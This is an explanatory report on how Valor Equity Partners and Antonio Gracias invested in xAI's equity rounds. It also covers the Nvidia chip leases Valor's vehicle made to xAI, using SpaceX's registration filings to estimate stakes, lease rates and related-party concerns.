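# Valor Equity Partners as an investor in xAI's funding rounds

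## Antonio Gracias, Valor Equity Partners and xAI

Valor Equity Partners is a private equity firm in Chicago that Antonio Gracias founded in 2001 and still runs. It raises money from pension funds, wealthy families and other investors to buy stakes in companies it expects to grow quickly. For about two decades, Gracias has invested in the companies of Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he has sat on several of their boards. Valor also invested in xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, raised money for it from others, and later bought computer chips to lease to it.

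Whether Valor was xAI's lead or anchor investor depends on how much it invested, how early, who negotiated the price, and whose money it was. Headlines are most likely to be wrong about whose money it was. An investor can put a lot of money into a company without setting the terms for the round, and can be close to a founder without its money being decisive.

### Whose money Valor invests

Valor describes itself as an "operational growth" investor, meaning it sends its own staff to help run the businesses it invests in. The firm writes on its staff page, *Meet the team*, "We're more than investors—we're operators." Its in-house Scale Group has done this work at Tesla and SpaceX.

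Most of the money Valor invests comes from clients. Every few years it raises a new flagship fund, a partnership in which the clients are limited partners, who put in money and share the profits but do not manage the fund or choose its investments. When Valor Equity Partners (2024) announced the closing of its sixth flagship fund, at $2.35 billion, it listed public pension plans, sovereign wealth funds, corporations, endowments, foundations and rich families among the limited partners, and xAI among the fund's first investments. Some of those clients therefore had money in xAI by August 2024. For the previous fund, which raised $1.7 billion, PE Insights named New York State's main retirement fund, the Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund and a Wyoming state investment board. That fund closed in 2021, two years before xAI existed, so these names indicate the type of client Valor has but do not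 establish who paid for xAI shares.

*It pays to be Elon Musk's friend as SpaceX goes public*, by the New York Times reporter Theodore Schleifer, draws on sworn testimony from two depositions that Gracias gave in litigation over Musk's pay at Tesla. Gracias testified that Valor takes 20% of the profits it makes for clients in the main funds that hold SpaceX shares, and that he personally receives about half of Valor's part. If such a fund made a profit of $1 billion, the limited partners would receive $800 million and Valor $200 million, of which about $100 million would go to Gracias. He would also earn a return on his own money in the fund, a stake he has called "large". If the fund lost money, the loss would fall on those who had invested in it, mainly the clients.

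Those percentages cover the funds that Gracias was asked about, and the vehicles Valor used for xAI may have had other terms. Valor's managers still decide what to buy, while most of the gain or loss belongs to other people. Reporters sometimes treat Valor's holdings as Gracias's own. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, priced the entire SpaceX holding of Valor's entities as "Gracias' stake". Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) more carefully describes him as controlling the position "through various funds".

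By its own statement, Valor managed about $55 billion at the end of 2025. The figure stands in the firm's description of itself at the foot of Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026), a press release from an asset manager that lent to one of Valor's funds. Valor had grown very fast to reach that size. The law firm that advised it on its fifth fund put its assets at about $7.3 billion in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Valor on Closing of $1.7 Billion Growth Fund V* (2021). Valor itself gave $17.5 billion in August 2024, and a conference biography, Vinci Compass' *Antonio Gracias*, has about $26 billion for the end of that year. (The 2021 figure is for "regulatory" assets, which firms calculate under official rules that also count money clients have promised but not yet paid, so the series is not perfectly like for like.)

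The firm's assets under management thus roughly doubled in 2025, rising by about $29 billion. Money raised by its flagship funds cannot account for that increase. Even the seventh and largest had raised only about $3.3 billion by November 2026, according to a secondary database, Venture Capital Archive's *Valor Equity Partners*. Assets under management normally include existing holdings at their current estimated value, so a rise in the price of SpaceX or xAI shares increases Valor's total without any new money from clients. Rising prices probably explain a good part of the jump, and money raised outside the flagship funds much of the rest.

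### Gracias's career with Musk's companies

Gracias began investing in 1995, while a law student, through a predecessor to Valor he started with $400,000. It mostly bought into manufacturers, but it also backed Confinity, a payments startup that later merged with one of Musk's to form PayPal. The two men met through that investment. Gracias then invested in Tesla in 2005, and Musk put money into Valor's first two funds, as Schleifer reports. Musk was therefore a Valor client long before the firm invested in xAI.

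Gracias joined Tesla's board in 2007 at Musk's request and stayed until 2021. For eight of those years he was lead independent director, whose role is to represent the outside directors in dealings with management. He testified that he had personally made between $900 million and $1 billion from Tesla before taxes by 2021. Critics have questioned how independent a director with such ties to Musk could be. Gracias joined SpaceX's board in October 2010, but he is not among the five directors it classified as independent in 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its stock market listing. He was also a director of the solar company SolarCity from 2012 to 2016, and in May 2026 he joined the boards of two more Musk companies, the brain-implant maker Neuralink and the tunneling firm The Boring Company.

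In 2008, when Tesla and SpaceX were both close to running out of cash, Gracias lent Musk $1 million. As SpaceX prepared to list its shares in June 2026, the loan circulated online as the origin of Gracias's fortune, and the headline of Business Today's *SpaceX IPO* (2026) paired it with his expected gains. Musk denied the connection. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Debunks Viral SpaceX Story* quotes him as saying that Gracias "did not receive any equity" for the loan, and Musk attributed the shareholding to many investments over two decades. Musk is not neutral about an ally, but the other evidence supports him. Valor paid $25 million for SpaceX shares in 2008, and Gracias estimated under oath that it had invested $400 million to $500 million in the company by 2021. Purchases on that scale are enough to explain a large holding. The loan does show that Gracias was willing to put up money when Musk's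 companies looked likely to fail.

Schleifer describes Gracias as "intimately involved" in organizing the financing for Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. That work is closer to what an anchor investor does than to ordinary share buying. After the deal closed, Gracias helped Musk with layoffs and the reorganization of the company. Musk renamed Twitter X and later merged it into xAI.

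In 2025 Gracias followed Musk into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created by President Trump, through which Musk sought deep cuts in federal spending. Fortune (2025) counted Gracias among Musk's top lieutenants there. He served as a volunteer "special government employee", a status that allows at most 130 days of work in a year. The AFL-CIO (2026), the American trade union federation, which has criticized Gracias, reports that he led DOGE's team at the Social Security Administration and then DOGE's immigration task force, and that he brought two Valor employees with him.

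Gracias stopped working on DOGE on July 1, 2025, a week after the date on an earlier version of the AFL-CIO's report. The federation links his departure to the report. Juan Sabater, Valor's co-president, told Fox News that Gracias had always planned to finish by July 4 (*Elon Musk ally who worked on DOGE leaves government*, 2025). The dates are consistent with both explanations.

Public pension plans had $1.8 billion in Valor's funds on behalf of members of one teachers' union, and the AFL-CIO (2025) suggested that Valor's limited partners look into whether government work was distracting Gracias from managing their money. According to the federation, Valor had recently organized a private sale of $1 billion in SpaceX and xAI shares and was taking part in talks about xAI's next funding round.

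### xAI

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a team of AI researchers and was its chief executive and a director from the start. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot and the family of models behind it. Much of its money goes to the very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where it trains those models. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company. Both deals exchanged shares for shares, so investors who backed the 2022 Twitter purchase and kept their shares became shareholders first in xAI's parent company and then in SpaceX without paying more. SpaceX listed its own shares in June 2026. It renamed its AI subsidiary SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. This section calls the company xAI throughout because that name fits the years when it raised money privately.

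### How a funding round works

A private company raises money in an equity round by selling new shares to a group of investors. Companies usually name rounds by letter, such as Series A and Series B. The investors and the company first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is the value of the business before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

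xAI's Series B, in 2024, shows the arithmetic. Investors put in $6 billion, and they and the company agreed on a pre-money valuation of $18 billion.

Post-money valuation = $18 billion + $6 billion = $24 billion

New investors' share = $6 billion ÷ $24 billion = 25%

The new investors' stake is $6 billion divided by $24 billion, not $18 billion, because the company now owns the $6 billion in cash as well as everything it had before. Suppose xAI had 900 million shares before the round. At a valuation of $18 billion, each share was worth $20, so $6 billion bought 300 million new shares, a quarter of the new total of 1.2 billion. An earlier shareholder with 90 million shares went from owning 10% of the company to 7.5%, but those shares were still worth $1.8 billion.

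All the buyers in the round shared the 25%, and each investor's stake depended on how much it paid. An investment of $600 million would have bought 2.5% of xAI, and $60 million would have bought 0.25%. The size of a stake does not by itself determine an investor's voting power, because a company can give some shares more votes than others.

In most rounds, the lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company, including a valuation such as xAI's $18 billion, and the other buyers then accept them. An anchor investor makes a large commitment early, which gives other investors confidence. The same firm can do both, but an anchor need not have negotiated anything. Apollo's press release on one of the chip leases uses the word "anchor" for the chipmaker Nvidia, as a limited partner in the fund that Valor manages. This is not evidence about who anchored xAI's share sales.

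Valor's own funds were small compared with rounds of this size. Valor planned first investments of $25 million to $75 million from its fifth fund, and $75 million would have been 1.25% of the Series B. Even its entire sixth fund would have covered less than 40% of the round. A firm that wants to invest more than its funds can provide may set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity for a single deal. Clients buy interests in the SPV, which buys the shares, so the company has one shareholder on its books even if hundreds of people have invested. Gracias has spoken of "single asset vehicles" in connection with Valor's SpaceX holdings, and these work in the same way. Because an SPV lets a firm with modest funds bring a very large sum to a round, the size of the investment is a poor guide to how much the firm itself has at risk.

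The evidence on each investor's role in xAI's rounds is uneven. Companies announce a round when it closes and often name the investors, but they rarely state how much each one invested. In its 2024 announcement, for example, Valor named xAI but gave no amount. Reporters often obtain amounts, valuations and accounts of the negotiations, but mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom stand to gain if a round looks popular. They also often write while the terms are still changing.

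SpaceX's securities filings are more reliable. Under American law, investors who buy newly listed shares can sue the company and its directors, including Gracias, over a materially false statement in the registration document. But SpaceX made those filings public only in 2026, after it had bought xAI and exchanged xAI's shares for its own. They are much better evidence of what Valor held and was owed by then than of who set the price of xAI shares two years earlier.

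## Company announcements and press reports: xAI's equity rounds

xAI announced three of its five share sales on its own website. The other two became known through a securities notice and press reports. All five can now be checked against SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which lists every series of preferred stock that xAI sold, with prices and numbers of shares. (Holders of preferred stock are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up.) The check matters because two of the announced or reported totals were well short of what xAI finally sold.

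| Date | Event | Amount announced or reported | Stock sold, from SpaceX's figures | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Series A | $135 million so far, of $1 billion sought | $750 million at $1.00 a share, plus 250 million shares held by X | None given |
| May 2024 | Series B | $6 billion | $7.0 billion at $11.97 | $24 billion post-money, based on $18 billion pre-money stated by Musk |
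| December 2024 | Series C | $6 billion | $6.0 billion at $21.65 | Reported at about $50 billion |
| March 2025 | Merger with X | No new money | 2.776 xAI shares for each X share | Stated by Musk: xAI $80 billion, X $33 billion after debt |
| Mid-2025 | Series D | $5 billion, plus $5 billion of debt | $6.4 billion at $36.56, including $2.0 billion bought by SpaceX | None given |
| January 2026 | Series E | $20 billion | About $19.4 billion at $75.46 | Reported at $230 billion |

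### The 2023 raise

In early December 2023, xAI notified the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Startup Seeks to Raise $1 Billion in Equity* (2023) reported that the notice did not name the investors. The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* reported that there were four investors and that xAI had a binding agreement to sell the remaining shares.

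The $135 million was the amount raised partway through the round. By the end of the year xAI had issued $750 million of preferred stock, and X held another 250 million shares, which at $1.00 each brings the total to $1 billion. X's quarter of the series fits Musk's promise that November that investors in X would own 25% of xAI. Investors who had backed the Twitter purchase therefore had an indirect interest in xAI from its first year.

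Valor probably did not buy Series A stock directly. Series A shares carried ten votes each, and when SpaceX bought xAI they were exchanged for SpaceX Class B shares, which also carry ten votes. The SpaceX shares that Valor's entities held in May 2026 were all Class A, with one vote each. Owners can convert Class B shares into Class A, so this does not rule out a direct purchase. But no notice or press report lists Valor among the 2023 buyers, and the earliest firm evidence of its investment is from 2024.

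### Series B and Series C

xAI named Valor first among the "key investors" in its Series B. After it came Vy Capital, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, the fund manager Fidelity, and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal with his company Kingdom Holding. The announcement gave no valuation. Musk supplied one in a post on X, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024): $18 billion before the investment. The $24 billion in Crunchbase's *xAI Makes It Official* is that figure plus the announced $6 billion.

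xAI in fact sold $7.0 billion of Series B stock during 2024, all at the same price. If Musk's $18 billion was the basis for that price, the final post-money valuation was $25 billion, and the new investors received 28% of the company instead of 25%.

xAI (2024) listed its Series C investors alphabetically, so Valor came second to last. Fidelity, Kingdom, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Vy returned. The newcomers included the asset manager BlackRock, the venture firm Lightspeed, the bank Morgan Stanley, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, and the sovereign wealth funds of Oman and Qatar. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined as "strategic investors", meaning companies with a business interest in xAI as well as a financial one. A securities notice put the number of investors at 97 without naming them, and the smallest investment was $77,593, according to OODA Loop's *xAI Valuation Reaches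 Over $40 Billion After $6 Billion Funding Round*.

That headline figure is probably the pre-money valuation, and the more common figure of $50 billion the post-money one. Musk's $18 billion valuation and the Series B price imply about 1.5 billion shares before Series B and 2.1 billion after it. At the Series C price of $21.65, those shares were worth about $45 billion, and the new $6 billion brought the total to about $51 billion. This estimate ignores any shares issued to employees between the two rounds.

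### The merger with X

No investor put in new money when xAI bought X in March 2025, so there was no round to lead. Musk announced the values himself. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts them at $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). CFO Dive also attributes the combined $113 billion to Musk's post.

Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, so the merger could go through without anyone outside his control accepting his two valuations. In an ordinary merger, each side's shareholders bargain for a high price for their own company, which gives the result some credibility. SpaceX accounts for the deal as a reorganization of companies under common control and carries the assets over at their old book values.

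The valuations still decided how shareholders divided the combined company. An investor with 1% of both companies would get 1% of the whole, whatever the ratio between the valuations. An investor with 2% of xAI and 0.5% of X would get 1.56% at Musk's values, but 1.70% if X had counted for only $20 billion. Valor had interests on both sides, since it owned xAI stock and Gracias had helped line up the money for the Twitter purchase. Fortune (2026) reports that Valor has put money into nearly every Musk company. But the size of any stake in X is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the ratio helped or hurt Valor.

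Musk's $80 billion valuation of xAI put its shares at about $34 each. The next share sale, Series D, came a few months later and gives a rough test of that price. Investors paid $36.56 a share, slightly more than Musk's price, but one of the largest was SpaceX, which Musk also controlled.

### Mid-2025

Press reports from the summer of 2025 describe xAI raising $5 billion in new equity and $5 billion in debt. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX had invested $2 billion, which Musk tacitly confirmed. Verdict described SpaceX's contribution as nearly half of the equity.

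The equity round, Series D, grew to $6.4 billion, with xAI issuing 175 million shares at $36.56 each. SpaceX held about 55 million of them, or 31% of the finished round. Those shares cost it $2.0 billion, as the Journal had reported. The debt also appears in SpaceX's accounts, as $3 billion of notes paying 12.5% interest and two loans of about $1 billion each.

SpaceX is better described than Valor as the anchor investor in this round. It bought almost a third of the stock, and its commitment was public while xAI was still raising money. Gracias had an interest in both SpaceX and xAI, since he was a SpaceX director and his firm's clients already owned xAI shares whose value the purchase supported.

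### $10 billion, $15 billion and $20 billion

In the autumn of 2025, the press reported several xAI fundraisings that are easy to count twice. September reports described a $10 billion raise at a $200 billion valuation, and by October Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025) treated a raise at that valuation as complete. In November the reported raise was $15 billion, and CNBC put the valuation at $230 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026). Musk publicly denied the September and November reports. On January 6, 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had completed its Series E at $20 billion, above a target of $15 billion.

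These figures almost certainly describe one round that kept growing. xAI's stock list has no entry between Series D at $36.56 and Series E at $75.46, so xAI did not complete a separate $10 billion sale of preferred stock at a lower price. By December 31 it had sold $13.5 billion of Series E. SpaceX does not give the dates of the individual sales, so Musk's denials may have been true on the days he made them. They were still poor forecasts, because most of the money arrived before the end of the year.

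xAI's announcement did not include the $230 billion valuation, but SpaceX's figures support it. The number of shares SpaceX issued to buy xAI a month later corresponds to about 3.1 billion xAI shares, worth roughly $233 billion at $75.46 each.

At the same time, Valor was managing a separate vehicle, reportedly $20 billion in size, for buying Nvidia chips and leasing them to xAI. xAI did not break its own $20 billion down into debt and equity, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out, so readers could not tell whether it included the chip money. MediaPost's *xAI Raises Billions In Additional Funding* treated Valor's place among the Series E investors as confirmation of an earlier report about the chip purchases.

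SpaceX's accounts show that the announced $20 billion was equity and did not include the chip vehicle. xAI sold $13.5 billion of Series E stock in 2025, then issued 78 million preferred shares for $5.9 billion in early 2026, which works out at the Series E price. Together these come to $19.4 billion. Tesla's $2 billion investment may be additional, since SpaceX issued Tesla's shares only in March, after a regulatory review. SpaceX records what it owes Valor for chips separately on its balance sheet, as debt, which stood at $4.5 billion at the end of 2025.

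### Whether Valor led

None of xAI's three announcements names a lead investor or gives any individual investor's contribution. Valor is listed first for Series B and Series E, and neither list is alphabetical. In Series E it is listed ahead of StepStone, Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign fund, MGX and Baron Capital, with Nvidia and Cisco listed separately as strategic investors. Valor's position may reflect a large investment, an early one or a long friendship.

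The explicit claim that Valor led appears on pages such as SalesTools' *xAI Raises $5 billion in Series C*, a database entry that dates the $5 billion round to November 2025. xAI closed its Series C in December 2024, at $6 billion, so the entry is not reliable evidence of who led the round.

The announcements don't name a lead investor, which doesn't rule one out, but other evidence about who set xAI's prices also suggests it wasn't Valor. Musk personally announced the Series B valuation and both values in the X merger. When he polled X users in the summer of 2024 on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, he added the condition that "several credible outside investors" would set the valuation. He was describing a group, and Valor, whose founder sat on SpaceX's board, would have been an odd choice of outsider to vouch for the price. By Series E, xAI could raise a third more than its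 target, so it had little need of a lead investor to bring in others.

Press accounts credit others for xAI's mid-2025 financing. Morgan Stanley arranged the debt, and Mike Liberatore, then xAI's chief financial officer, had a key role in the fundraising, according to Verdict.

### How much Valor's vehicles paid

SpaceX's registration document lists the holdings of 30 Valor entities, and a few of these holdings are enough to work out what the entity paid for its xAI stock. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, rounded up, and SpaceX later split each of its shares into five. Reversing these steps gives the number of xAI shares, and multiplying that number by the price of each series shows whether the cost comes to a round sum.

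Tesla provides a test of the method, because the size of its investment is known. It held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares in May 2026.

18,990,195 ÷ 5 ÷ 0.1433 ≈ 26.5 million xAI shares

26.5 million × $75.46 ≈ $2.0 billion

Without the rounding, the answer is within a few hundred dollars of $2 billion. Four of Valor's entities give equally clean results:

| Valor entity | SpaceX shares | Matching series | Implied cost |
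|---|---|---|---|
| VSV II XAI Holdings | 1,197,160 | Series B | $20 million |
| VG AI Holdings | 783,920 | Series D | $40 million |
| VG 2.0 | 4,272,795 | Series E | $450 million |
| CV Consortio N | 4,652,600 | Series E | $490 million |

These are inferences, since neither Valor nor SpaceX has published the purchase prices, but matches this exact are very unlikely to be chance. They imply that Valor's vehicles invested $1 billion or more across xAI's rounds, including at least $940 million in Series E, just under 5% of that round.

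The true total is probably higher. Valor's sixth flagship fund also invested in xAI, and the holdings of two larger entities, VG 1.0 and VGX 1.0, do not equal a round dollar amount at any single xAI share price. These two may have bought in several rounds or may also own stock in other Musk companies. The known part of Valor's Series E investment is smaller than both Tesla's $2 billion and the $3 billion that Sacra attributes to HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company.

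SpaceX's section on dealings with insiders lists the chip leases but no purchases of xAI stock by Valor. The section covers pre-merger agreements only if they were still in effect after the merger. It would therefore leave out completed share purchases, so their absence is little evidence that Valor made none.

### Selling access to other investors

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Gracias was offering outside investors access to Musk's private companies. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republished the story, describes how this worked at SpaceX, where insiders received shares and then sold interests in them through SPVs. According to the summary in TBPN Digest (2025), Valor packaged both SpaceX and xAI shares for wealthy outsiders. The AFL-CIO's figure of $1 billion for a private sale of the two companies' shares may come from the same reporting, so it should not count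 as independent confirmation.

The Valor entity with xAI in its name is firmer evidence that the firm used separate vehicles for xAI stock, but the name does not show whose money was inside. Valor's charges are not public. TBPN Digest says such vehicles usually charge 2% to 3% of the investment each year, plus a share of the profits.

xAI receives money from a vehicle's purchase only if the shares are new. The four purchases in the table match the prices of xAI's own rounds, so they probably brought the company new money. If Valor instead sold clients an interest in shares that it or someone else already owned, the payment went to the seller. Reports of Valor "raising money for xAI" can cover both kinds of deal.

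### Valor's staff

The evidence that Valor lent staff to one of Musk's companies concerns Twitter, not xAI. After Musk fired Twitter's chief financial officer in October 2022, Valor's team informally filled in, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Valor employees also worked on long-term forecasts and helped the banks that were trying to sell Twitter's debt. The arrangement began before Musk founded xAI and continued after he renamed Twitter X, so it overlapped with xAI's first months.

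Jonathan Shulkin, a former co-president of Valor, became xAI's chief revenue officer in late 2025, according to Komo, an online directory of limited reliability. LittleSis, a database that volunteers help to compile, confirms his Valor post and lists him as manager of its Valor Siren Ventures (VSV) fund. The initials match those of the entity that appears to have bought $20 million of xAI's Series B, so Shulkin may have been responsible for an investment in xAI before he worked there. When the post of chief financial officer fell vacant in 2025, Musk gave it to Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had worked on the Twitter purchase.

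## Financing documents: the chips Valor buys and leases to xAI

Besides buying xAI's shares, Valor raised a fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI), to buy computer chips for xAI's data centers. VCI owns the chips and rents them to xAI, which can use billions of dollars' worth of hardware without paying the full price at delivery or selling more shares. VCI's investors receive the rent left after the fund pays its lenders, and they still own the chips when the lease ends.

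### How a lease works

Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a one-page summary of notes that the asset manager arranged in February 2026, gives the fullest terms for any of Valor's chip purchases. The deal works as follows:

1. Investors led by Valor put $1.9 billion into a new SPV, VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC.
2. The SPV borrows another $3.5 billion from lenders led by Apollo, with the chips as security.
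3. It buys $5.4 billion of AI chips directly from the manufacturer.
4. It leases them for five years to CTC Property, an xAI subsidiary.
5. CTC pays the rent and also covers taxes, insurance and maintenance, an arrangement known as a triple net lease.
6. The SPV pays its lenders out of the rent and passes what remains to its investors.
7. After five years, the SPV still owns the chips and can sell them or lease them again.

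The lenders carry the least risk because they have first claim on the chips, they lent only 65% of the purchase price, and SpaceX guarantees the rent. They receive a fixed 7.375% a year until the notes fall due on February 18, 2031. VCI's investors are paid after the lenders, so they gain or lose the most from the chips' resale value.

In this financing document, Apollo does describe the equity as "Valor-led." But the equity is in a vehicle that owns chips, and leading it gave Valor no say over the price of xAI's shares.

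Nvidia, the fund's anchor investor, had a commercial reason to take part, since VCI spends its money on Nvidia's chips. Apollo's January 2026 press release does not include the size of Nvidia's investment, and it is not public how much of its own money Valor put in.

### Three leases

The plan became public in July 2025, with a press report that Valor was raising $12 billion to buy chips for xAI. Later reports put the vehicle at $20 billion. What xAI actually signed is in SpaceX's registration document:

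| Lease | Signed | Total payments | Debt SpaceX recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October lease | October 12, 2025, amended November 10 | $6,986 million | $4,507 million at the end of 2025 |
| January lease | January 2026, amended February 18 | $6,633 million | $5,365 million at the start |
| April lease | April 24, 2026 | $6,587 million | None by March 31, 2026 |

The rent payments total $20.2 billion, close to the reported size of the vehicle, but they cover the cost of the financing as well as the chips. The chips alone probably cost about $16 billion, if the April purchase was similar in size to the other two.

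xAI's subsidiaries paid $885 million under the leases in 2025 and another $1,917 million from January through April 2026. That is 14% of the total within seven months of the first signing. On March 31, SpaceX owed $9.04 billion on the October and January leases together.

Apollo's January press release also describes a $5.4 billion purchase with $3.5 billion of financing. This was probably a separate loan of the same size as February's, though the release could be an early announcement of the February deal. Apollo wrote on January 7 that its funds "have led" the financing, which suggests it was already done. The October lease is also about the right size. Adding the $885 million of payments to the year-end debt and subtracting the year's $66 million of interest gives an original balance of about $5.3 billion. If there were two loans, Apollo and the lenders it led have provided about $7 billion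 for chips that xAI uses.

X.AI Corp., part of the xAI group, guaranteed the October lease when Valor and CTC completed the deal in November 2025. xAI was still a separate company then, and SpaceX bought it three months later. Roytburg infers from SpaceX's guarantee that xAI could not have obtained the financing on its own credit, but the dates don't support that for the October lease. SpaceX's registration document now describes all three leases as guaranteed by SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries", so it is unclear whether SpaceX itself ever took on the October guarantee. SpaceX's own guarantee clearly matters for the January lease, where Apollo credits it with supporting the notes' investment-grade rating.

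### What the January lease pays

Neither Valor nor SpaceX has published an interest rate for the leases, but an implied rate can be calculated from the payments and the price of the chips. For the January lease, the best match is the $5.4 billion purchase by VCI Asset Holdings 2. This inference is fairly safe because SpaceX recorded $5,365 million of debt for the lease, and the notes fall due exactly five years after the lease was amended on February 18.

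Suppose CTC pays the $6,633 million in 20 equal installments, one at the end of each quarter. Each is then $331.65 million. The quarterly rate *r* is the one at which those payments are worth $5,400 million at the start:

5,400 = 331.65 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−20] ÷ *r*

The rate is about 2.04% a quarter, or 8.2% a year. If CTC paid at the start of each quarter instead, it would be about 9.1% a year.

This treats the chips as worthless after five years. Any resale value would raise the return, especially for the investors who put up the $1.9 billion, because the lenders' share is fixed. The next table assumes the SPV repays its notes in equal quarterly installments and leaves out Valor's fees, which are not public.

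| Resale value after five years | Annual return on the whole $5.4 billion | Annual return on the $1.9 billion of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 10% of cost ($540 million) | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| 20% of cost ($1,080 million) | 12.9% | 20.2% |

So if xAI pays its rent in full, VCI's investors make a moderate profit even if the chips end up worthless, and a large one if the chips sell for a fifth of their purchase price. Gracias described the fund similarly in Apollo's press release, saying it offers investors quarterly cash payments and "upside through ownership of the compute assets".

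The true rate on the January lease is probably higher than 8.2%, because CTC seems to have paid a large sum early. The new lease should have raised SpaceX's debt to Valor from $4,507 million to $9,872 million. At the end of March the debt was $9,041 million, so SpaceX had repaid $831 million of principal. Only $455 million of principal on the October lease was due for all of 2026, so most of the $831 million probably went toward the January lease. An early payment of about $700 million, followed by equal installments, would put the rate at roughly 9% to 10%.

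The October lease was more expensive. At the end of 2025, CTC still had $6,101 million to pay on a debt of $4,507 million. If it pays in equal quarterly installments over about five years, the interest rate is 12% to 13%, close to the 12.5% on xAI's secured notes from June 2025. The lower rate on the January lease is consistent with the arrival of a stronger guarantor.

### SpaceX's lease with Apollo

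In December 2026, SpaceX signed a much larger chip lease, this time with an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter article, gives the terms from SpaceX's filing. The entity will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment in batches. SpaceX pays 15% of each batch before the entity buys it, then repays the rest over 19 quarters at an average rate of about 8.28%.

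Valor appears to have no part in this deal. The newsletter does not mention the firm, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) likewise describes Apollo as both financier and lessor. Apollo, which lent to Valor's vehicle in February, now manages the lessor itself. Both accounts of the filing are secondhand, so Valor could still have a smaller role, such as an investment in Apollo's entity.

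SpaceX can buy the equipment from Apollo's entity for a nominal sum once it has paid everything due, while Valor's vehicle keeps its chips. At the same interest rate, the Valor lease is therefore worse for SpaceX by whatever the chips are worth after five years. The closeness of 8.28% to the 8.2% in the worked example therefore doesn't show that Valor charged the going rate.

SpaceX was also a safer customer by December. Spread evenly over five years, the three Valor leases cost about $1 billion a quarter. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, less than that rent. In the third quarter its revenue was $7.56 billion, according to Second Order by TKN. A lessor dealing with xAI at the start of the year had good reason to ask for more. Apollo's entity is getting 15% up front, so the early payments to Valor are not in themselves a sign of special treatment.

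### Why SpaceX records the leases as loans

SpaceX classifies the October and January deals as failed sale-leasebacks, meaning that, for accounting purposes, control of the chips never passed to Valor. In an ordinary sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment, takes it off its books and rents it back. American accounting rules do not allow the company to take the equipment off its books if the lease would count as a finance lease, which SpaceX describes as one that lets it substantially use, or pay for, the entire asset over its estimated life. SpaceX expects servers to last five or six years. The leases run for about five years, and the total rent is more than the chips cost.

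"Failed" means only that the transaction did not qualify as a sale for accounting purposes. Valor's vehicle can be the legal owner while SpaceX keeps the chips on its books as property and treats the money from Valor as a loan. SpaceX then divides each payment into interest and principal, as with any other loan. The interest on the leases came to $186 million in the first quarter of 2026.

Apollo describes the SPV as buying the chips directly from the manufacturer, which seems to conflict with the description of xAI as the seller. The accounting rules can treat a lessee as the seller if it controlled the equipment before the lease began. xAI may have ordered the chips before Valor's vehicle paid for them, which would reconcile the two descriptions.

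Roytburg says that PwC, SpaceX's auditor, "refused" to accept the deals as normal leases, and that normal leases would have kept the financing off the balance sheet. No such dispute appears in SpaceX's notes on the leases, and the second claim is wrong. SpaceX's stated policy keeps only leases of twelve months or less off the balance sheet, so a five-year lease would have appeared there either way. An operating lease would, however, have been listed under other liabilities rather than debt.

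### Whether SpaceX pays a fair price

Gracias is a SpaceX director, so the leases are related-party transactions, and the usual test is whether unrelated parties would have agreed to the same terms. Nell Minow, who chairs the governance firm ValueEdge Advisors, told Roytburg that among the insider deals she had seen in four decades, "that's the worst". Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, noted that SpaceX says its dealings with Tesla are on terms "no less favorable" than an outsider would get, but gives no such assurance about Valor. He argued that if the rent is too high, the excess could amount to a "disguised dividend" for Gracias.

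The sentence is missing, but it is also missing for most of SpaceX's other insider deals. SpaceX gives the assurance for its own commercial agreements with Tesla, worth $147 million in 2025. It gives none for xAI's agreements with Tesla, worth $506 million that year, or for the property xAI rents from a company Musk owns. The omission is therefore weak evidence about Valor in particular. Still, investors lack an assurance that SpaceX could easily have given if it had compared prices.

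Minow and Willens also noted that SpaceX does not disclose whether Gracias recused himself when its board approved the leases. SpaceX's board would have had no reason to vote on the October lease, because xAI was not yet part of SpaceX when CTC signed it. The same is probably true of the original January agreement, since the merger took effect on February 2. The lack of disclosure does matter for the February 18 amendment, SpaceX's guarantee and the April lease, which all came with the merger or after it. SpaceX's formal policy for reviewing insider deals came only with its stock market listing, after CTC had signed all three leases.

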